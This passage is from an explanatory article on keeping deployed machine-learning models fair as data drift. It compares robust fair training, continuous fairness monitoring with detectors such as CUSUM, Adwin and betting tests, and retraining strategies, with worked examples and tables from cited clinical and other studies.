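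A more realistic test used income records from the 1990s for training and from the 2010s for deployment. A sample of 1,000 newer records gave an estimate for c of 14.0 points, against a true value of 14.7, and resampling improved on fair training alone even though the inputs had also changed. But a developer with 1,000 recent outcomes has had to wait for them to arrive, and already has some of the data needed for retraining.

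### How fair models have fared on changed data

In *Is It Still Fair?*, Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2025) compared 4 ordinary algorithms with 7 designed for fairness on 5 data sets, using 10 fairness measures and 3 measures of predictive performance. In several cases, drift made supposedly fair models seriously unfair. This supports the complaint that fairness at release may not last, but it doesn't show that robust training would have prevented the unfairness.

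Deho and colleagues also found that the size and direction of the drift did not correlate with the size and direction of the resulting unfairness. This is compatible with the bounds, which only limit the worst case. A large shift may leave a fairness gap unchanged if it affects inputs that the model treats alike. But the finding means that a developer can't judge the likely harm from the amount of drift alone, and that a high bound may cause needless worry.

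The strongest evidence for this view comes from medicine. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on 12,024 American cases to sort photographs of skin conditions into 27 categories. A prediction counted as correct if the right category was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points on American test cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

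To find out why, they tested each part of the data separately, reweighting cases so that a difference in age, for instance, wouldn't be mistaken for a difference in disease. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Among patients of the same age and sex, the prevalence of three categories differed. The images also differed after allowing for age, sex and condition. A method that assumes only one of these changes would therefore not have been valid.

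In a second case, an attempt to make a model fairer backfired. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on patients in general intensive care units at a US medical centre to predict who would stay more than three days, then applied it to the centre's cardiac units. They adjusted its outputs to equalise error rates between age groups. In the general units, this cut the accuracy gap between age groups from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the adjusted model had an accuracy gap of 11.4 points, and the gap in error rates rose from 5 to 16 points. One likely reason is that the original model served patients aged 45 to 64 relatively badly in the general units but relatively well in the cardiac units, so a correction in their favour would widen the gap in the cardiac units.

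Both cases involve a move to different patients, which may be a more severe shift than gradual drift at one site. The fairness methods tested also did not account for shift. But the cases show why a guarantee for one kind of change could be falsely reassuring, since Schrouff and colleagues found that fairness achieved on the training population can be proven to carry over mainly when only the demographic mix changes.

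### When nobody knows which shift is coming

Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* that developers often can't get data from future settings, and that most real shifts are compound, meaning that several parts of the data change together. It is unclear how useful a fairness guarantee is under these conditions.

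Supporters reply that they need a range of possible shifts, not a forecast. Chen and colleagues use a worst case instead of a prediction, and Taturyan and colleagues' method works without knowing the eventual mix of groups. Even a poor estimate can help. In one of Roh and colleagues' synthetic tests, where the true correlation was 60% of its training value, resampling made the model fairer for every assumed value they tried above 30%. Chen and colleagues also compare a fairness claim without a bound to a measurement published without its uncertainty. Stating the range also lets staff tell when the population has moved outside it and the guarantee no longer applies.

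This approach works well when it is unclear how much the data will change, but less well when it is unclear what will change. A hospital that has allowed for any plausible share of patients over 80 has no protection if doctors start ordering a blood test more often, or if a new treatment changes outcomes for only one group. Schrouff and colleagues suggest collecting data early from the places where the model will run, testing which parts differ, and using a robust method only if its assumptions hold. They also recommend a silent trial before staff act on the model, and monitoring its fairness afterwards.

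### What the guarantee costs

The loss of accuracy varies between data sets. Giguere and colleagues maintained that Shifty loses none if it has enough data. Buchner and colleagues could not confirm this, and noted that the original comparison used different classifiers and optimisers for Shifty and the other methods, which makes the guarantee's effect on accuracy hard to isolate. On COMPAS, Taturyan and colleagues' method achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than two standard fairness methods. On census data, all the methods were within half a point of one another in accuracy when the aim was equal true-positive rates. When the aim was equal selection rates, Taturyan and colleagues' method lost more accuracy than the others in reaching a small gap in those rates.

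A wider range of possible changes also leaves fewer acceptable models. If the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", a hospital has to collect more data, narrow the range, accept a larger gap or do without the model. For their intensive-care model, Schrouff and colleagues considered keeping only the inputs that meet the conditions for fairness to transfer. No input met them, so this strategy would have left a model with no inputs, which can only give every patient the same score.

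## The case for continuous monitoring

Robust training protects people only against the kinds of change that a developer anticipated. Continuous monitoring measures the gaps between groups while the model is in use, so developers can act when a gap changes, even if they didn't predict the cause. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) borrows the argument from control engineering that a controller that measures its own results copes with surprises much better than one that follows a fixed plan. For example, a thermostat keeps a room warm in an unexpected cold spell that a timer wouldn't respond to.

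People's reactions to a model are especially hard to predict. Voice assistants, for example, work less well for non-native speakers. If those speakers stop using the product, they contribute less data, and the next version may work even worse for them. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a remedy designed in advance can backfire if its designers misjudge how people will respond. They also note that monitoring a model doesn't require knowledge of how it works, so an independent body could do it.

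Monitoring can shorten the time before an alarm, though it can't undo the harm done in that time. In the previous section's example, the model missed 60 extra people because of a six-month delay. With a two-month delay, it would have missed 20. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* likewise argues that constant monitoring of clinical models should feed directly into maintenance to reduce the time between drift and action.

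### How the main detectors work

A drift detector has to tell a lasting change from ordinary fluctuation. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, does this by adding up small deviations. For a gap measured every month,

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + this month's gap − baseline − allowance)

The baseline is the average gap while the model was working as intended. The allowance is a small excess the developer is willing to ignore each month. The detector raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. In the invented series below, the baseline is 4 points, the allowance is 1 point and the threshold is 8.

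| Month | Gap in true-positive rate (points) | Gap − 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 2 | 8 (alarm) |

The underlying gap rose from 4 to 7 points in month 5, and the alarm came in month 8. The blip in month 3 had no lasting effect. No single month stood out, so a rule that waited for a gap of 10 points would have missed the change. A lasting rise of d points takes about threshold / (d − allowance) months to detect. Here that is 8 / (3 − 1), or 4 months. A threshold of 6 would have raised the alarm a month earlier, but it would also produce more false alarms. This version reacts only when the gap grows. Detecting a shrinking gap, which may be a sign of levelling down, requires a second sum with the signs reversed.

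Adwin, which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, doesn't need a separate baseline period. It keeps a window of recent values, such as a 1 for every wrong prediction and a 0 for every right one, and tries cutting the window into an older and a newer part. In the simplest version, it raises an alarm and drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than

√(½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ))

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total, and a smaller δ means fewer false alarms. If δ is 0.001 and each part holds 5,000 predictions, the error rate has to change by about 6 points. With 500 in each part, it has to change by about 17. Practical versions use a lower limit when errors are rare. The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after an alarm, so nobody has to choose in advance between a week and a year of data.

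Both detectors need a quantity to follow. Davis and colleagues used miscalibration, which they measured with a dynamic calibration curve. In its simplest form, the curve is

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

If a is 0 and b is 1, the predictions are right. After each patient's outcome, the algorithm moves a and b slightly in the direction that would have given that outcome a higher probability. For example, if a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has the outcome, a step size of 0.01 raises the curve at that point from 20% to 20.4%. One such patient has little effect, but a run of them moves the curve away from the predictions.

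Davis and colleagues set Adwin to react only when miscalibration increased. They then updated the model on the window of recent patients that Adwin had kept, so Adwin determined both when to update the model and which data were recent enough to use. A fairness monitor would need a separate calibration curve for each group.

### Why weekly testing causes false alarms

A standard significance test's 5% false-alarm rate applies only to a single run. Running it on fresh data every week for a year gives a 93% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵²), even if the model stays perfectly fair. Retesting all the accumulated data each week slows the increase but doesn't stop it.

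Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish pointwise from uniform guarantees. With a pointwise guarantee, a monitor has a 95% chance of being right at any given moment, but on an endless run it will almost certainly be wrong at some point. With a uniform guarantee, it has a 95% chance of never being wrong, however long it runs. A monitor that may run for years and trigger expensive repairs should have a uniform guarantee.

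One fix is to make each test stricter than the last, allowing a false-alarm rate of 2.5% in the first week, 1.25% in the second, and so on. The total false-alarm rate then can't exceed 5%. But by the tenth week the allowance is only 0.005%, so a change that begins then has to be very large for the test to detect it.

In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) tried repeated tests with and without correction on credit, census and insurance data. The uncorrected tests produced far too many false alarms. In the few cases where these tests found unfairness fastest, they also gave false alarms more than half the time. The corrected tests were usually slower than the method Chugg and colleagues proposed.

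### Tests built as bets

Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that a model is unfair. In each round, an auditor takes one person with the outcome from each of two groups and checks whether the model flagged them. The sceptic's money changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (A − B))

A is 1 if the model flagged the person from group A and 0 if it missed them, and B is defined the same way for group B. The sceptic must choose the stake, λ, before seeing the results. With a stake of 0.5, the sceptic's wealth grows by half if the model flagged only the person from group A, halves if it flagged only the person from group B, and otherwise stays the same.

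If the true-positive rates are equal, wins and losses are equally likely, and no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The auditor can therefore check after every round and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm.

Suppose the true-positive rates are 80% and 60%. The model flags only the person from group A in 32% of rounds and only the person from group B in 12%. With a stake of 0.5, the sceptic typically reaches $20 after about 65 rounds. If the rates are 80% and 70%, the same stake earns almost nothing, because one loss more than cancels one win. A stake of 0.25 would reach $20 in about 225 rounds. The method of Chugg and colleagues therefore adjusts the stake based on past results, and can also bet in the other direction.

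The guarantee against false alarms holds even if the population changes or someone retrains the model, as long as the two groups' rates stay equal. It assumes that the auditor sees a representative sample of each group, or knows enough about how the sample was chosen to reweight it. The test will eventually detect a gap that opens and stays open. Detection isn't guaranteed if the gap closes again, although Chugg and colleagues found that a long enough gap usually triggers an alarm.

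Most organisations would accept some gap. To allow for this, the auditor subtracts the tolerated gap from A − B in each bet and plays two games at once, one for each direction. The auditor then raises an alarm when either game has multiplied its starting money by 40, instead of 20.

The betting test can show that a model is unfair but cannot show that it is fair. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, designed a test that can reach either conclusion. It compares how well the data fit a gap above the tolerated limit and a gap below it, and stops when one fits much better. On income data with a limit of 5 percentage points, the test needed about 200 decisions on average to find a 17-point gap in selection rates, but about 2,400 to find a 9-point gap. When the gap in true-positive rates was about 8 points, most runs ended without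 a conclusion. The test rarely gave a wrong answer, but Pitsiorlas and colleagues did not prove an error rate for it. It also assumes that the model and data stay the same throughout the audit, so it suits occasional inspections better than continuous monitoring.

### An interval after every decision

The monitor that Henzinger and colleagues built in 2023 gives a range for the size of the current gap after every decision, which an alarm does not. In their main example, a bank lends to people in two groups, and the gap is the difference between the groups' average credit scores. Each loan changes this gap because a borrower's score rises by one point after repayment and falls by one point after a default, which moves the average of a group of N people by 1/N.

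The monitor corrects for changes in a group's average score. Suppose a group has 100 members, and three of them apply in turn with scores of 6, 4 and 8. The first two repay their loans, and each repayment raises the group's average by 0.01. The monitor subtracts the changes that came before each application, which leaves 6, 3.99 and 7.98. Each of these estimates the original average, and their mean is 5.99. Adding back the total change of 0.02 gives a current average of 6.01.

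It then adds a margin for chance. On a scale from 0 to 10, their theorem gives a 95% interval of about ±1.9 points for the difference between two groups after 1,000 applicants from each, and about ±0.6 after 10,000. The guarantee is pointwise, meaning that the 95% applies to each check separately, not to all checks together.

The main assumption is that whoever runs the method knows how much each event changes the group's average. A bank may know this, but a hospital has no formula for how a new treatment will change mortality in one group. The method is therefore more useful for feedback loops that somebody already understands than for drift from outside. It also treats each applicant as a random member of their group, which is doubtful because people who apply for loans differ from people who don't.

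*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) offers both pointwise and uniform intervals for gaps in selection rates and true-positive rates, with the uniform intervals being wider. Neither version was designed for drift. Both assume that the chance of each event depends only on the current state of the system, and that these chances never change. If the monitor can't see the whole state, they also assume that the system has run long enough to settle into a steady pattern.

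Learning about the future requires some assumption about how the system changes. Cano and colleagues give the example of a coin that comes up tails for any number of tosses and then heads forever. A monitor can't work out the long-run average from the tails it has recorded, however many there are. Measuring how a model has treated groups so far is much easier and requires no assumption about change.

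### Choosing which groups to monitor

All of these methods need someone to name the groups in advance, so a change in an unnamed group can go unnoticed. Giobergia and colleagues automated the choice. Their method lists every combination of recorded characteristics that covers at least 1% of the training data, such as women under 36 in private-sector jobs. In the census data, this produced 192,099 overlapping subgroups. For each one, the method compares accuracy in a recent window with accuracy in a reference window:

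t = |old accuracy − new accuracy| / √(variance of the old estimate + variance of the new one)

The method flags a subgroup if t is above 5. If accuracy falls from 90% to 75% in a subgroup with 400 people in each window, t is about 5.7, so the method flags it. With 100 people in each window, the same fall gives a t of 2.8, so the method does not flag it.

The threshold is high because the search covers 192,099 subgroups. At the more usual threshold of 2, chance alone would flag almost 9,000 of them. At 5, it would flag fewer than one on average.

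In another test, Giobergia and colleagues blurred photographs of celebrities in one subgroup at a time. Their method missed 2% of these changes and raised no false alarms, while Adwin, applied to overall accuracy, missed 24%. Finding the exact subgroup was harder. In one run, the altered subgroup ranked 17th, and many of those above it were smaller parts of it, so staff would still have to work out what the flagged subgroups had in common. The method also needs outcomes, and it can't find a group defined by a characteristic that nobody recorded.

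### Comparing scores before outcomes arrive

Outcomes can take months to arrive, but a model's scores are available immediately. *FairCanary* describes a monitor that compares the scores of two groups rank by rank. It sorts each group's scores and divides them into the same number of equal-sized bins, for example ten. It then subtracts the average of one group's top bin from the average of the other's, and does the same for each lower bin. The differences are in the same units as the scores, so a gap in predicted salaries is measured in dollars.

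The paper demonstrates this with a simulated model that predicts starting salaries for 20,000 job seekers a day. On the second day, a software fault recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as having only a first degree. The gap between men's and women's average predicted salaries rose from $156 to $8,677, to women's disadvantage. Someone monitoring only the share of each group predicted to earn above a chosen salary could have missed the fault. The shares differed by 8 percentage points at $100,000 and about 1 point at $200,000, both below the study's alarm level of 20 points.

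FairCanary also helps find the cause of a gap in scores between groups. Many monitoring systems already break down each prediction into contributions from the model's inputs. FairCanary averages these contributions within each group and subtracts one group's averages from the other's, so the differences add up to the gap. On the second day, education accounted for most of the gap.

Without outcomes, however, the monitor can't show whether a difference in scores is justified. It would also miss the young women's pay rises in the earlier example, because they left the model's scores unchanged. The paper recommends using the method alongside measures that need outcomes.

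### A fairness monitor tested on simulated patients

In July 2026, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan tested a CUSUM fairness monitor in *KAISEN*. They ran 48 simulations of patient records, three for each of 16 diseases. The monitor compared patients who had commercial insurance with those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. For each window of 1,200 patients, it calculated the gaps between the two groups in true-positive and false-positive rates and tracked the larger one. After 20 windows, the researchers made the model progressively worse at detecting illness in the poorer group.

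They set the alarm threshold as a multiple of the gap's standard deviation over the first eight windows, and compared three multiples.

| Threshold | Changes detected | Average delay | False alarms | Windows per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 |

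At the middle setting, the model scored an average of about 3,000 patients between the start of the change and the alarm. This average understates the delay because it excludes the eight runs in which the monitor never detected the change. The false-alarm rate was about 5% per window.

The errors depended much more on the simulated population than on the disease. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets of simulated patients, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. In the set with most of the missed changes, the gap fluctuated more during the first eight windows, so the rule set a higher threshold. A hospital that copies another hospital's threshold could therefore get constant false alarms, or no alarms even when something is wrong. Eight windows are also very few for estimating a standard deviation. The simulation can't show how often real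 monitors fail, but it suggests that each hospital should tune its monitor on its own data and retune it when its patients change.

### What to do after an alarm

It makes sense to check the data pipeline first. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, which draws on more than two years of running a commercial service, reports that pipeline faults are common. A measurement may switch from kilograms to grams, or another system may start sending a category in a different format. Retraining on the faulty data would only fit the model to the errors, and the quickest remedy may be to go back to the previous deployment.

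If the data are sound, the next step is to identify the kind of drift, which determines the remedy. Staff can compare the affected group's inputs before and after the change, then its prevalence, then the outcomes of people with similar inputs. Different outcomes for similar people point to concept drift only if prevalence shift can't explain them. As the skin-condition study showed, several kinds of drift can happen at once. A change in prevalence may require only corrected scores, while concept drift calls for retraining and perhaps repeated bias mitigation.

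Diagnosis can fail without anyone noticing. KAISEN's automatic diagnostic chooses between two explanations for a gap between groups. Either the model relies on misleading inputs that stand in for group membership, or the worse-served group's recorded outcomes contain more errors. To test for misleading inputs, the diagnostic replaces the suspect values with those of a better-served group and measures how much the scores change.

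The diagnostic was right in all 144 controlled cases. Roy and colleagues then deliberately gave it the wrong list of suspect inputs. The model was the source of the problem in all 48 runs, but the diagnostic reported no significant problem in 36 and attributed the problem to the patient records in 12. Its output gave no sign of the mistake. When both causes were present, it still identified only one. A clean result therefore means little unless the report also lists which inputs the diagnostic examined and why.

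### When alarms pile up

Critics of monitoring can reply that alarms are useless if nobody has time to answer them, and the KAISEN figures support this concern. A hospital that checked 16 models for 15 patient characteristics each would have 240 gaps to follow. If each gap produced a false alarm every 21 windows, the hospital would get about 11 false alarms per window. Roy and colleagues warn that clinicians who receive too many false alarms about patients may start to ignore the real ones, and the same is probably true of the people who maintain models.

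Most of these false alarms are avoidable. The hospital could decide how many it will accept across all 240 gaps and set each threshold accordingly. With the betting test, keeping the chance of even one false alarm at 5% would mean raising the alarm level from $20 to $4,800. Because the sceptic's money grows exponentially, detection would take less than three times as long: about 180 rounds instead of about 65 in the example with true-positive rates of 80% and 60%. A tolerated gap would also prevent alarms about differences too small to matter.

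Software can respond to some of the real alarms by updating the model. Davis and colleagues' system recalibrated the mortality model twice in ten years, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a faster system for COVID-19 patients in New York. After every 500 new patients, the system checked calibration on the latest 2,000, and it tried several kinds of update whenever miscalibration passed a limit. The updated models stayed well calibrated through successive waves of the pandemic and always outperformed the originals.

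Both systems, however, monitored the whole population, where better calibration is an uncontroversial goal. Closing a gap between groups is harder to leave to software because it can make the model worse for one group or widen a different gap. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* leaves combining monitoring with automatic correction to future work. For now, an organisation that monitors fairness needs enough staff to investigate the alarms it expects. If it has too few, it would do better to monitor fewer gaps and respond to every alarm.

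## The case for regular retraining

Regular retraining mainly needs recent records with known outcomes, while monitoring fairness needs staff who can choose groups, set thresholds and investigate alarms. Supporters of retraining argue that most unfairness after release comes from outdated training data, so a model fitted to current data will usually be fairer. In the earlier example of young women's pay, a frozen model misses most of the women whose pay has risen. A model refitted to new pay records could learn the new relation even if nobody had thought to check women under 36.

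Supporters add that regular retraining doesn't require comparing groups, which suits organisations that don't record sensitive attributes. But a retrained model can learn a change specific to one group only if its inputs distinguish that group. Davis and colleagues left race and ethnicity out of the inputs to their surgical models. If risk changed only for Black patients, a refitted model could capture the change only to the extent that other inputs, such as existing illnesses, differed by race. Otherwise it would average the risks for Black patients and other patients, giving wrong estimates for both.

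There is good evidence that models become unreliable when they are not retrained. *ABCinML* (2022) describes a model for detecting toxic comments whose gap in selection rates varied between 5 and 17.5 percentage points over time. Its ranking score varied between 0.72 and 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Retraining on a growing set of records made the model more accurate, which supports retraining for accuracy more directly than retraining for fairness.

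### Five sizes of update

Retraining is the strongest of five options.

| Update | What changes | Quantities estimated from new data |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | Nothing | None |
| Correct the intercept | All log-odds move by the same amount | 1 |
| Recalibrate linearly | The log-odds are also stretched or compressed | 2 |
| Recalibrate flexibly | A curve replaces the straight line | Several |
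| Refit | The model learns the effect of every input again | All of the model's coefficients |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Correcting the intercept means

new log-odds = a + old log-odds

and linear recalibration means

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

*A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of the first correction. A model predicted which prostate cancers were indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. Its developers had fitted it to 409 patients, 20% of whom had indolent cancer. Among 278 men in a Dutch screening programme, the share was 49%, and the model's predictions were far too low. The best value of a was 2.58, which multiplies the odds by about 13 and turns a prediction of 20% into 77%. The change in prevalence alone would have required multiplying the odds by only about 4,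 so the two populations must also have differed in some other way.

A second model predicted death within six months of a brain injury. Deaths rose from 24% in the original data to 34% in the new data, but the intercept needed almost no correction because the patients' recorded characteristics already accounted for the higher risk. However, the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Linear recalibration with b = 1.25 and a of about 0.13 lowers a predicted risk of 10% to 7% and raises one of 70% to 77%.

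A shared recalibration gives everyone with the same old score the same new score. If a score of 20% is right for men but too low for women, it cannot correct the score for both. The developer must either recalibrate each group separately, which requires the sensitive attribute, or refit the model.

Refitting a neural network can mean several things. The most common method in the review *Updating methods for artificial intelligence–based clinical prediction models* is to keep the network's first layers, add new ones and then train the whole network on new data.

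### Choosing the size of the update

A stronger update estimates more from the new data, so it can fit chance patterns as well as real ones. When Vergouwe and colleagues refitted the prostate model to the 278 men, the coefficient for one biopsy grade changed sign, but the model ranked patients no better than before. Its predictions also became too extreme. After allowing for overfitting, the best value of b for correcting them was 0.86, where 1 is ideal, and it was 0.76 when the model was refitted to only the first 100 men.

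The test first compares a full refit with the original model and keeps the original unless the refit fits the new data significantly better. If it does, the test compares the refit with an intercept correction and then with linear recalibration, and selects the first one that the refit doesn't significantly improve on. For the prostate model, the refit was significantly better than the original (p < 0.001) but not significantly better than an intercept correction (p = 0.40), so the test selected the intercept correction.

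This test relies on a comparison designed for regression models. In *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) developed a test that also works for models such as random forests. It fits each possible update to resampled versions of the recent data and measures the prediction errors on records left out of the fitting. It then chooses the mildest update whose error is not significantly higher than the lowest. The choice depends on the amount of data as well as on the drift, because with few records only a large difference in error is significant.

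Such caution can work against a small group. If refitting would cut the error rate from 30% to 10% in a group that makes up 2% of patients, the overall error rate would fall by only 0.4 points. That drop could easily be too small for the test to distinguish from chance, and the test would then select a milder update. In their 2025 surgical study, Davis and colleagues excluded refitting from the test's options, so the study provides little evidence on whether full retraining restores fairness.

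### Fixed schedules and triggered updates

How often to update is a separate choice. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) combines different sizes of update with intervals from three months to two years for a model of survival after lung transplants. Some well-known clinical models already follow a schedule. QRISK, a British model of cardiovascular risk, is updated yearly, and the American College of Surgeons updates its surgical risk models twice a year.

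The alternative is to update only when a drift detector raises an alarm. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares the two approaches over nine years. Regular retraining gave an average ranking score of 0.661, and triggered updates gave 0.641. The paper counts each retraining as 5 units of cost and each recalibration as 1. It reports a total of 45 units for regular retraining and 12 for triggered updates, a saving of 73%. But the triggered updates it lists, one retraining and two recalibrations, add up to 7 units, so the saving may be larger.

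Scheduled retraining has an advantage for fairness. An alarm based on overall performance often misses a change in a small group, but a scheduled refit can pick up the change even if no one has noticed it. The drawback is that the model may be updated long after the change. With yearly updates, the delay averages six months, and it is longer if outcomes take time to arrive.

Retraining can also make a model worse if people have been acting on its predictions. Suppose a model flags a severely ill patient, and doctors respond with treatment that saves the patient. The records now show a severely ill patient who survived, so the next version may learn that similar patients are at low risk. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports a study of this effect. With the true-positive rate held at 90%, a mortality model's specificity fell by 9% to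 39% after a single retraining. Specificity here is the share of survivors the model correctly leaves unflagged. If doctors act on flags more often for one group, the harm could be greater for that group.

### All past data or a recent window

Suppose a model's records include 100 people from a small group each year. The share with the outcome was 5% for five years and has just risen to 15%. A developer who trains only on the latest year has about 15 people with the outcome, so the estimated rate will be right on average but have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Training on all six years cuts the margin to about 2 points, but the estimate will then average 6.7%, less than half the current rate.

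Older records can also count for less. If each year counts half as much as the next, the estimate is about 10%, closer to the truth but still too low. This weighting would worsen the estimates for another group whose rate had not changed, because it discards useful information about that group. The best window may therefore differ between groups in the same model.

*When the Past Misleads* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied the dilution problem in simulated data with 5,000 people in each of 50 periods. It always tested the model on the latest period while adding older and older data to the training set. When the relation between inputs and outcome had changed in only one group, adding old data made the model worse for that group and slightly better for the other, so the gap between them grew. When only the inputs had changed, the gap stayed flat.

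They then predicted which first-year students would return for a second year, using records of 1.3 million students at 23 US community colleges. Adding older training data improved accuracy at some colleges, made little difference at others, and at a third set raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. Gaps in ranking accuracy between groups defined by sex and ethnicity tended to be larger where the relation had changed more for one group than for another. No group did worst at every college, so a college can't use another's results to decide how far back its training data should go.

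Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) compared training windows in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*. Their models predicted weeks with repeated, prolonged episodes of very high blood sugar in 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes. They divided each of four data sets into six chronological batches, with different children in each batch. They compared a frozen model with models retrained on the latest batch, on all earlier data, or on a random sample of all earlier data about the size of one batch. The table shows the average gaps in true-positive rates, in percentage points.

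| Training data | Sex | Age | Carer's education | Household income | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 | 0.59–0.62 |
| Latest batch | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Sample of earlier data | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 0.64–0.65 |
| All earlier data | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 | 0.64–0.65 |

Retraining on all earlier data gave smaller gaps than the frozen model for every attribute. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that using only the latest batch consistently widened disparities, but their averages don't fully support this, since the latest batch gave the smallest gap for sex and a smaller gap than the frozen model for education. Retraining on all earlier data also did less well on other measures. For example, the education gap in ranking scores was 10 points with all earlier data and 7 with the frozen model.

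Each batch held only about 17 to 30 children, so differences of a few points may be chance. The small random sample did almost as well as the full history, perhaps because it drew on more children than a single batch did. With so few children, a shortage of examples probably mattered more than outdated examples, which would also explain why these results seem to favour old data more than Yao and colleagues' results do.

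Retraining on all earlier data also gave the most stable predictions. Models fitted to resampled versions of the same data disagreed least under this strategy, with an average arbitrariness score of 0.07 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 when retraining on only the latest batch. Even so, up to 7% of predictions changed from one update to the next. Predictions changed frequently for about 5.4% of children from lower-income households, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. A family could therefore get conflicting advice from two versions of a model that were equally accurate overall.

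### Forgetting an absent group

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers often continue training the existing one on new records alone. This can cause *forgetting*, in which a model loses what it learned from earlier data. Suppose the ideal weight for a blood test is 1 in group A and 2 in group B, and a model that serves both uses 1.5. Group B's clinic then closes for a few months. If each update moves the weight halfway towards 1, it falls to 1.06 after three updates. The model will underestimate the test's importance for group B when the clinic reopens. Refitting from scratch on a recent window has a similar problem if the window contains nobody from group B.

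One remedy is to keep some old examples and include them in every update. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2023), in *Sustaining Fairness via Incremental Learning*, give the example of a CV-screening system that starts with software jobs and later handles sales and marketing, where the mix of men and women may differ. At each update, their method penalises changes in how the model represents the stored examples. It also penalises any information about the sensitive attribute in its representations of old and new examples. In their experiments, it made fairer decisions than other methods that learn in stages.

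The method chooses stored examples by outcome class, not demographic group, so a small group could still be missing from the store. To protect that group, a developer would have to reserve places for it, which again requires the sensitive attribute. Stored examples also go out of date if the group's pattern changes while the group is absent.

### Checking whether an update narrowed a gap

An organisation can retrain without sensitive attributes, but it can't show that retraining made the model fairer without them. Comparing this year's gap with last year's isn't enough, because the population may have changed. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, apply the updated and frozen models to the same new people, whose records played no part in training or in the decision to update. They then calculate

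change = average over all periods of (size of updated model's gap − size of frozen model's gap)

A negative result means that updating reduced the gap on average. But chance makes small gaps look larger than they are. Even if two groups have identical true-positive rates, their rates in a sample will usually differ a little, and these errors don't cancel out because the gap is an absolute difference.

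Suppose the frozen model has a true-positive rate of 50% in both groups, while the updated model has 50% in one and 55% in the other. Updating has increased the gap by 5 points. Ceross and Zhu calculate that with 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, the estimated increase would average only 3 points. Averaging over more periods makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this error. In one simulated audit, the gap appeared to shrink by 1.9 points when it had really grown by 2.1. An auditor should therefore report each group's rates as well as the gap, and be wary of a small apparent improvement.

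### When the supplier updates the model

Many organisations can't retrain the model they use because a supplier owns it. In their 2022 commentary, Davis and colleagues noted that licences for clinical tools may forbid a hospital to recalibrate or retrain them, and that poor documentation can limit its options further. If its patients change between releases, the hospital may have to choose between using an inaccurate model and switching it off. Small hospitals may have too few patients to reliably update even the models they are free to change.

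The supplier of a hosted language model can also change it when the customer wants it to stay the same. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked such models to decide whether to invest in start-ups, and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way under the same name a year later. All the models favoured founders from elite universities in every round of testing. In the model that remained available, this advantage had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. The successors to the original models showed the same bias to different degrees, and in one of them it had a greater effect on whether the model invested than on how much it invested.

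Newer versions are not reliably less biased either. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, had 12 language models each invent 10,000 people, then measured how strongly characteristics such as gender and ethnicity were linked to occupation, education and social class. Bias did not fall steadily from one generation to the next, and some biases that had declined at first returned in later releases. However, a language model's successor may differ in much more than the age of its training data.

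Neither study compared a model's answers with true outcomes, so neither measured gaps in error rates. Few if any published studies seem to measure how those gaps change between versions of a hosted model. Customers may also get little time to measure this themselves. Facchini found that suppliers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and gave less than they promised in both cases that could be checked. A customer could run a fixed set of test cases with known outcomes on every new version. Since a model can change while keeping the same name, the customer would also need to repeat the test regularly between announced releases.

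## The case for repeating bias mitigation at every update

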